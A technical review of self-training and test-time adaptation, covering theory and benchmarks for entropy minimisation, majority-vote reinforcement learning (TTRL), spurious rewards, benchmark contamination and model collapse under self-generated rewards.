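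Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved that self-training can remove a spurious feature completely. They study a linear classifier with two equally common classes, and they rescale its weights to length 1 after every training step. Their result covers entropy minimisation and a form of pseudo-labelling that relabels the data after each step, which they show to be equivalent. The main conditions are:

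- **No link in deployment.** The spurious feature follows a bell curve around 0 in the deployment data and is independent of both the label and the genuine features.
- **Separated classes.** The genuine features form clusters that some classifier can separate well without the spurious feature. Each cluster has a single peak and is neither too wide nor too narrow.
- **A good start.** The source classifier already has a low loss on the deployment data, gives the genuine features a weight of at least 1/2, and relies little on the spurious one. The variance that the spurious feature adds to the score must be no more than about 0.03, and sometimes less.

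The remaining weight on the spurious feature then shrinks towards 0. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, but the number of unlabelled examples grows with its fourth power, so halving the permitted weight takes 16 times as many examples. In the simpler case where the genuine feature is a single number that follows a bell curve within each class, a classifier that starts out accurate enough provably becomes the best possible one.

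The proof replaces entropy with the similar function e^(−|score|). If the shape contributes 4 to the score and the background adds or subtracts 1, the average loss is (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵)/2 = 0.028. Without the background it is e⁻⁴ = 0.018, so training reduces the background's weight. The loss curve is steeper at low scores, so lowering the score by 1 adds more loss than raising it by 1 removes. If the shape contributes only 1 and the background 4, the average loss is again 0.028, but removing the background would raise it to e⁻¹ = 0.37.

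Chen and colleagues also describe a less obvious failure, in which the model is right and extremely confident about most inputs but unsure about a few. The confident inputs have almost no effect on the update, while the uncertain ones move the model towards the spurious feature. The theorem therefore requires clusters whose scores spread over a range.

They tested the result on neural networks. In one experiment, hair colour matched gender for every face in the source data but not in the deployment data. Self-training raised the accuracy of gender predictions from 81% to 88%, and most of the mistakes it corrected had come from hair colour. In another experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its label with probability 0.95 in the source data, and self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the probability was 0.97, the starting accuracy was only 72%, and self-training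 lowered it to 67%.

### How often the conditions hold

Researchers can build a test set in which the background is independent of the bird. In ordinary use, the link between them is more likely to weaken than to disappear, because new photographs of ducks still mostly show water. The theorem doesn't cover a weakened link. The clusters may not be separate either. In medical imaging, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* found that a shift can merge clusters of different classes before adaptation begins, and that entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping.

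The starting accuracy is harder to judge, because measuring it requires deployment labels. It also doesn't fully predict whether adaptation will help. The Waterbirds model started at 81.8%, slightly above the face model, yet Tent reduced accuracy on its worst group. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues kept training on labelled source faces during self-training, whereas Tent uses only the deployment images. Chen and colleagues also reported only overall accuracy for these experiments, so their results don't show whether every group improved.

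Correction can sometimes succeed even when the source data lacks a group. The face experiment had no source examples of some combinations of hair colour and gender, but the network had evidently learned enough from the faces themselves. But if every source invoice is American, nothing in training teaches the invoice model to use the address when it reads a date. This resembles another failure case that Chen and colleagues describe, in which the genuine feature starts with no weight and entropy minimisation only strengthens the spurious one.

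Chance can affect the outcome even when the starting model and settings are the same. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on blurred images, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. To reduce this risk, they adapt several copies of the model, push them to differ and combine their predictions, which improved accuracy by about 1 to 4%. Like any vote, this does not correct the errors that most of the copies share.

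### Results on natural shifts

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested methods on shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, countries and users. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets and compared ordinary training with seven methods, including self-training and pretraining on the unlabelled inputs. They tuned the methods' settings on labelled data from a third set of places or users, separate from the source and test data. For some datasets they also had the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples, so they could measure how much a model could have gained from those labels.

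| Task and measure | Source labels only | Simple pseudo-labels | Best method with unlabelled data | True labels for the added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, accuracy in worst region | 34.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital, average accuracy | 82.0 | 67.7 | 91.4 | not measured |
| Animals at new camera sites, F1 score | 32.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
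| Toxic comments, accuracy in worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 54.2 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

On the satellite images, the best method gained 3 points, while using true labels gained 24. On the three datasets not in the table, every method did worse than ordinary training. The clearest success was on the tissue slides, with a method called SwAV. It first learned features by grouping similar unlabelled slides, without using a classifier's predictions, and then trained on the source labels. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so this shift is probably more like fog than like a misleading background.

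Pseudo-labels lowered accuracy on the same slides by 14 points. Accuracy on source hospitals rose from 90.6% to 91.3%, so a developer who checked only labelled source data would have missed the drop.

FixMatch also did worse than ordinary training on the slides and satellite images, while Noisy Student, a related method, did better. FixMatch creates pseudo-labels from the start of training, whereas Noisy Student first finishes training a teacher on the labelled data. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that constant relabelling is harmful. Chen and colleagues' method relabels even more often but starts from a finished source model, so starting with a weak model may matter more than relabelling often.

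In the toxic-comment task, even true labels for more than a million extra comments raised worst-group accuracy by less than 3 points. Ordinary training favours average accuracy, so more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily improve accuracy on a small group.

### When the mix of groups changes

The best response to a shift depends on its cause, which a summary of the unlabelled data can hide. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, study two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, with a cut-off at 0 between them. Adaptation moves the cut-off to the average of the deployment inputs. Suppose the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −2 and +2, and the deployment average is 1. If both classes have moved up by 1, moving the cut-off reduces the error rate from 8.0% to 2.3%. If the classes haven't moved but the upper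 one now makes up 75% of the inputs, the same change raises the error rate from 2.3% to 11.9%. The average is the same in both cases, but the full distribution would distinguish them.

Changes in class proportions also impair much more complex methods. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) combined natural shifts in 14 datasets of images, text and tables with artificial changes in class proportions. They tested 13 methods on 560 pairs of source and deployment data, training more than 30,000 models. Many methods helped when the proportions stayed the same, but when the proportions changed severely, most did worse than a model with no adaptation.

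Two corrections repaired much of the damage. During training, Garg and colleagues sampled the deployment inputs so that each pseudo-label appeared equally often. After training, they estimated the true class proportions with methods such as that of Lipton and colleagues, and re-weighted the model's predictions to match. Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the class proportions had changed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions had stayed the same. No method was best in every case, but for text the best overall choice was the source model with re-weighted predictions and no other adaptation.

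Re-weighting whole classes doesn't help the model classify ducks on grass if waterbirds are as common as before. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) therefore applies the correction to pairs of label and spurious attribute, which treats the four Waterbirds groups as four classes. Suppose landbirds on land make up 47.5% of the source data and waterbirds on land 2.5%, but each makes up 25% of the deployment data. For a duck on grass, the model gives "landbird on land" a probability of 0.8 and "waterbird on land" 0.2. Multiplying each probability by the group's deployment share divided by its source share gives 0.42 and 2.0. After normalising, the corrected probability of a waterbird is 83%.

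This corrects a systematic error without deployment labels, but the source data must record each image's background and include examples of every group, and each group must look the same in deployment as in the source data. If the source data contains no waterbirds on land, their old share is 0 and the correction is undefined.

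## Language models that learn from their own majority answers

Taking a language model's majority answer removes sporadic errors, as with the smudged digit, but the model has to generate dozens of answers to every question. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on its own majority answers so that a single sample is more likely to match the majority.

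### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and each answer gets a score called the reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

When developers train a model on mathematics, they usually give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. TTRL uses the majority answer instead:

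1. Sample 64 solutions to an unlabelled question.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in this answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model on 32 of the solutions, then vote again with the updated model.

Zuo and colleagues mostly used a training algorithm called GRPO, which weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose three of five sampled solutions give 12 and two give 15. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each 12 gets a weight of +0.82 and each 15 gets −1.22. If the correct answer is 15, training makes it less likely. If all five solutions give the same answer, every weight is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

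### Results on mathematics and science questions

Zuo and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same unlabelled questions. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options. The number before "B" in a model's name is its parameter count in billions. All the models are small and date from 2024 and 2025.

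| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to the MATH-500 questions, and it improved almost as much as when they trained it on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others.

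On the AIME questions, the first majority votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct, because the wrong answers were scattered. A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong.

This figure overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose that among ten samples, two give the same wrong answer, one gives the correct answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. Seven of the ten rewards are correct. But GRPO gives a weight of +2 to each sample with the repeated wrong answer and −0.5 to each of the others, including the correct one, so training on this question does not push the model towards the correct answer.

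The questions with correct majorities explain more of the gain. Before training, single answers were right 12.9% of the time and majority votes 37% of the time, so matching those votes would bring single answers close to the 40.2% they reached after training. On every benchmark, the model's single answers after TTRL were more accurate than the original model's majority votes among 64 samples. All questions share the same parameters, so an improvement learned on one can correct the majority on another, much as Tent's adjustments for easy foggy photographs also help with hard ones.

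Accuracy improved less on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

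### Two sources of error in a vote

A vote can be wrong because the model prefers a wrong answer, or because an unlucky set of samples outvotes the answer it prefers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one sample is correct and m the number of samples, which is odd so that there are no ties. Then define:

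- B is 1 if the model's more likely answer is wrong (ρ below 1/2) and 0 if it is right.
- V is the probability that the vote goes against the model's more likely answer.

The probability that the vote is wrong is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

If the model prefers the right answer, U equals V. If it prefers the wrong one, U equals 1 − V, because only an unlucky set of samples can then produce a correct vote. V shrinks exponentially with the number of samples:

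V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

When a model that is right 60% of the time is sampled five times, the majority vote is correct if three, four or five of the samples are correct. The probabilities of these outcomes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the vote is correct 68% of the time. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the vote is correct 32% of the time. V is 32% in both cases.

| Samples | Vote correct if ρ = 60% | Vote correct if ρ = 40% | V | Upper limit on V |
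|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 98% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 32% | 90% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 15% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 2% | 13% |

The limit is loose for small votes, but it shows that V approaches zero as the vote grows, unless the model is exactly undecided. More samples therefore make the majority answer more consistent, whether it is right or wrong. In the extreme case of the Spanish date, the model reads it correctly in 3% of samples, so a vote among five is right about once in 4,000 tries.

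Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of another 30. Replacing a single sample with a majority vote among 101 samples raises average accuracy from 54% to 69%, but lowers accuracy on the 30 questions from 40% to 2%.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to the trained model. Let α be the share of questions on which the model prefers a wrong answer. Their limit on the trained model's expected loss contains α, a term for V and a term for the limited number of questions. More samples per question reduce the term for V, and more questions reduce the last term, but neither reduces α, which is 30% in the example. They add that α generally can't be measured without outside information, for the same reason that the company couldn't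 tell the two worlds apart from its scans.

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win without a majority. The 3 under the smudge wins with 45% because the 8 has only 40%. On the AIME questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its samples on average. The outcome depends on the gap between the two most frequent answers, and a small gap takes many samples to detect.

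### Gains and losses across five models

Wang and colleagues tested TTRL on six benchmarks, using five models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. They measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training, because a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop. The table shows two of the benchmarks. The second is the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has 1,351 multiple-choice questions. PC-Dr.DPO is Wang and colleagues' own method.

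| Model | AMC: before | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO | MMLU-Pro mathematics: before | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0% | 33.6% | 32.3% | 39.5% | 10.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 72.4% | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 46.8% | 53.7% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5% | 29.9% | 34.6% | 43.5% | collapsed | 45.8% |

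Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, TTRL raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. The largest measured loss was on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. That is near random guessing, since most of the questions have ten options. The two smallest general Qwen models also lost slightly on GPQA. They had started at 24.1% and 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their initial votes contained little information.

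AIME has 30 questions, and after TTRL several models scored 3.3%, 13.3%, 16.7% or 20.0%, which correspond to whole numbers of questions. Each score is an average over 32 samples per question, so the samples probably agreed on nearly every question. This suggests that mistakes that used to vary from sample to sample had become systematic.

Wang and colleagues also found that Llama-3.2-3B still solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its first majority votes had solved, and that it learned to solve some new ones. The problems it stopped solving show that wrong pseudo-labels on some questions can damage correct answers to others.

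### Smaller updates when the vote is close

PC-Dr.DPO is designed to limit the damage from unlucky votes. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In PC-Dr.DPO, the preferred answer agrees with the pseudo-label.

For each question, the method calculates κ, the share of samples that give the chosen answer, and sets β = 2κ. It then weights each pair in proportion to ν^(1/β), where ν is the current model's probability that the preferred answer wins the comparison. Pairs with a high ν change the model less, since their effect is proportional to 1 − ν. A close vote produces a small β, which shifts weight towards these pairs and makes the update smaller.

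Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.5 and 0.8. If 31 of 32 samples give the chosen answer, the pairs' weights are 44% and 56%, and the weighted average of 1 − ν is 0.33. If only 8 samples do, the weights are 28% and 72%, and the average falls to 0.28. If all 32 agree, there is no losing answer to pair with the chosen one, so the method leaves the question out of this update.

This addresses only sampling variation, because κ measures how likely another vote is to give the same answer, not whether that answer is right. For the Spanish date, κ would be about 0.96 for the wrong reading, so the method would treat the vote as highly reliable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

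The method also replaces the vote count with a score based on how much the latest update raised the probability of each sampled solution. In addition, it stores a question's solutions once all samples agree, and trains on them again if a later vote contradicts them. Removing this store lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. However, the store would also preserve a wrong answer if all samples agreed on it.

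PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 combinations, including two in which every method collapsed. Compared with no training, it raised accuracy in 27 combinations, lowered it in one and collapsed in the other two. With Qwen2.5-3B on AMC, using the same β for every question reduced its accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0%, so adjusting β to the closeness of the vote seems to help.

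Other variants also try to make the pseudo-labels more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most existing variants still depend on how often the model gives each answer. They therefore share TTRL's difficulty when the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

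### Rewarding confidence

Some methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes one measure of confidence, the negative average of the logarithms of the probabilities of the k most probable next tokens (words or parts of words). With k = 2, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 give a confidence of 0.80, while 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31. The second value is higher because a very probable first token leaves almost no probability for the second.

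In the tests by Wang and colleagues, RENT, which rewards low entropy, collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations, compared with three for TTRL. Rewarding confidence has the same weakness as Tent, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

An improvement after TTRL doesn't prove that the votes caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

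| What earns a reward of 1 | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer, using only questions where the vote was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about the answers, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards had little effect or reduced accuracy.

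Qwen models often write out a solution as Python code without running it, and Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to this. Before training, 65% of answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training increased the share to about 90%, even with random rewards. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this shift would have raised the total from 49.4% to 57.6%. That is 8 of the 21 points gained, so something else must account for the rest.

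In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can favour a model's existing habits. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. It cancels further upward pushes above the upper limit and further downward pushes below the lower one. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random upward pushes on that token are therefore never cancelled, but some downward ones are, so tokens the model already strongly prefers become even more likely.

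Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculate that the bias from these limits is too small to guide learning. The limits make the model's answers less varied (lower in entropy), but in their experiments this alone did not guarantee higher accuracy. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that the effect is not limited to Qwen's mathematics models.

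*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed even the questions, training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on separate problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the strings alone gave a sharply different result. The model can't have learned any answers from random strings, so the paper attributes the gain to an ability the model already had but rarely used.

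TTRL's results on other models are mixed. Shao and colleagues ran it on ten models and found consistent gains for Qwen but often none for Llama and OLMo. Zuo and colleagues then tested more models and reported that Llama-3.2-3B improved from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues measured a similar increase for the same model, from 40.3% to 57.4%, so this gain seems reliable. Training settings may explain the disagreement, since Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL can fail when the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, is poorly chosen.

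### Contaminated benchmarks

Another possibility is that the models had already seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
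| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only this first part. The AIME 2025 problems were released after the Qwen2.5 models, which fits the absence of exact matches.

Wu and colleagues tested the rewards on fresh problems by generating arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps and training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. Rewarding every incorrect answer quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that on MATH-500, random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and looks for the mechanism inside the network.

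Their experiment did not include TTRL's ordinary reward, which is correct whenever the majority answer is correct, so it doesn't show that majority voting fails on fresh problems. Wang and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 suggest that it can work, since TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B from 6.1% to 17.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 8.0% to 15.2%. But these gains amount to two or three questions out of 30, and two of the other three models collapsed.

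Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the Llama results on MATH-500 or the gains from training on random strings. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the explanations based on GRPO's limits, contamination and the strength of the original model, but leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

### Starting scores that are too low

Some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. Most reported much lower starting scores than those from the models' developers or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model with a suitable prompt and settings. Wu and colleagues found that one cause of low starting scores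 was putting questions into the official chat format, which lowered the MATH-500 accuracy of two Qwen base models by about 20 to 28 points. These models had no training in conversation.

The original TTRL results show signs of the same problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical ability. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 after training with TTRL. Many of the original solutions probably ran until they hit the 3,072-token limit.

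TTRL raised this base model from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. The instruction-tuned version started at 73.2% in Wang and colleagues' tests, and TTRL raised it only to 77.9%. Its developers had also trained it further on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. But it suggests that a 40-point gain can come mostly from abilities that ordinary training would also bring out.

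The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with random rewards for comparison. Majority rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards did, so most of the gain can't be credited to the information in the votes.

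## Why prolonged training on majority answers fails

The gains from training on majority answers tend to come early. If training continues, the model's agreement with itself keeps rising while its accuracy falls. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the reason. It proves that, under certain assumptions, such training drives a model towards the answer it preferred at the start, whether or not that answer is right.

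### How the majority answer takes over

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a known form: multiply the probability of every possible answer text by e^(reward/β), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others, a full update changes the majority answer's share of the probability from p to

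p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each full update multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by the constant e^(1/β), where p is that answer's share. If β is 1 and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.6, its odds are 1.5. One full update raises the odds to 4.08 and the share to 0.80. A second, with the updated model as the new reference, raises them to 11.1 and 0.92. If the majority answer is wrong and the correct one starts with the remaining 0.4, the correct answer's share falls to 0.20 and then 0.08.

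An actual training step covers only part of this distance. He et al. prove that the share still converges to 1 if every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance and the majority answer never changes. As the share approaches 1, the remaining gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier version of the result, and *Co-RL* (2026) derives the same tendency for votes among a limited number of samples.

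To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% within 50 steps.

The multiplication repeats only if the reference is updated along with the model. If the reference remained the original model, the best share in the example would stay at 0.80 however long training continued. In practice, the penalty is often absent or too weak to matter. Experiments by He and colleagues normally used no penalty, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that strength, the multiplier is e^200, which would take almost any starting share to nearly 1 in a single full update.

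### When two answers are nearly tied

The majority answer can change if another answer is close behind. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this on multiple-choice questions with ten options. A few unlucky groups of samples early in training can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own parameter, the runner-up wins if random noise exceeds the majority answer's initial lead. The typical size of this noise is proportional to the square root of the step size, so quartering the step size halves the noise. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

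Before training three language models, Hwang and colleagues calculated how likely each answer was to win. Their forecasts were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. They also continued training on 1,792 questions where one answer had already reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it on any of them.

Chance can therefore correct a systematic error if the right answer is a close second. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the favourite was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. But the same noise can replace a correct favourite with a wrong answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how correct answers disappear in this way during training.

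### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. Here they rewarded confidence rather than agreement with a vote, giving a solution a higher reward if the model assigned its tokens a higher average log-probability. The model's default answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave.

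A net gain of one problem in 25 is far smaller than TTRL's gains on whole benchmarks, so most of those gains probably come from effects between problems. Such effects would also explain why single answers after TTRL were more accurate than the original model's majority votes. He et al. found this even with votes among 1,024 samples.

### The rise and fall

For their longer experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority rewards improved results on three competition benchmarks at least as much as rewards based on the true answers. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy on the benchmarks fell. Changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of samples usually changed only when this collapse happened. With the most stable combination of settings they found, it happened after about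 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

Larger votes made the collapse happen sooner. It occurred within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass. He and colleagues attribute this to the stronger majority signal from a larger vote, which makes the model converge faster.

They compared five rewards, each with its own tuned settings:

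| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most frequent answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from equal | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token probabilities | Repetitive text |
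| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution has a probability of 35% and a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.003%. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but the model can then raise its reward by repeating a phrase, because repeated words are easy to predict.

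Other researchers have also seen training on majority answers fail. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines for three Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 training steps on science problems. In one solution, the model correctly calculated that a mixture needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All the samples agreed, so these answers earned the full reward. The sharpening theorem can't explain this failure by itself, because 0 is unlikely to have been the model's most common answer to both problems before training.

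### Time to collapse as a measure of a model

Some models last much longer than others under this training. The base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while for a Qwen model with additional training on worked solutions, over 80% of rewards were still correct at the end. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards match rewards based on the true answers. With settings that speed up collapse, this step ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, and measuring the collapse took 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

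He and colleagues present the measure as needing no labels, but they define it by comparing the rewards with the true answers. The majority reward is not a substitute, because it also approaches 1 in runs that never collapse.

A reward based on checking had more lasting success. In the Countdown puzzle, combining given numbers to reach a target is hard, but checking a solution is easy. The model wrote an expression, then judged it under a separate prompt. Its judgements became less reliable around step 200 but recovered, and accuracy continued to rise. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to over 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so the method depends on how well the model follows checking instructions.

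### Small and large sets of problems

He et al. next varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, always with 600 steps and 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Repetition cannot be the cause of the collapse, since the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

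He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also remained stable and improved results on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. They therefore regard training on a small test set as a safe use of majority rewards. However, these experiments used only one model. Wang and colleagues saw two of their five models collapse when trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, so a small set may reduce the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it.

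### Improvement from wrong majority answers

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems that it usually got wrong. To find them, they sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and chose problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. Training used the majority answer among eight samples. One or two of these majority answers were right in a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

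A model can therefore improve on other problems even when the pseudo-labels on its training problems are wrong. But the training did not correct the model's answers to the 32 training problems. By the end, it consistently gave the same wrong answers to them. If a company trained a model on the invoices it needed to read, the same process could make the errors on those invoices permanent while the model got better at reading others.

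The experiment also doesn't show that wrong votes contain useful information, because it had no comparison run with random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards can greatly improve a Qwen model. AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 are also older than the Qwen3 model, and *Checking the Checkers* warns that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

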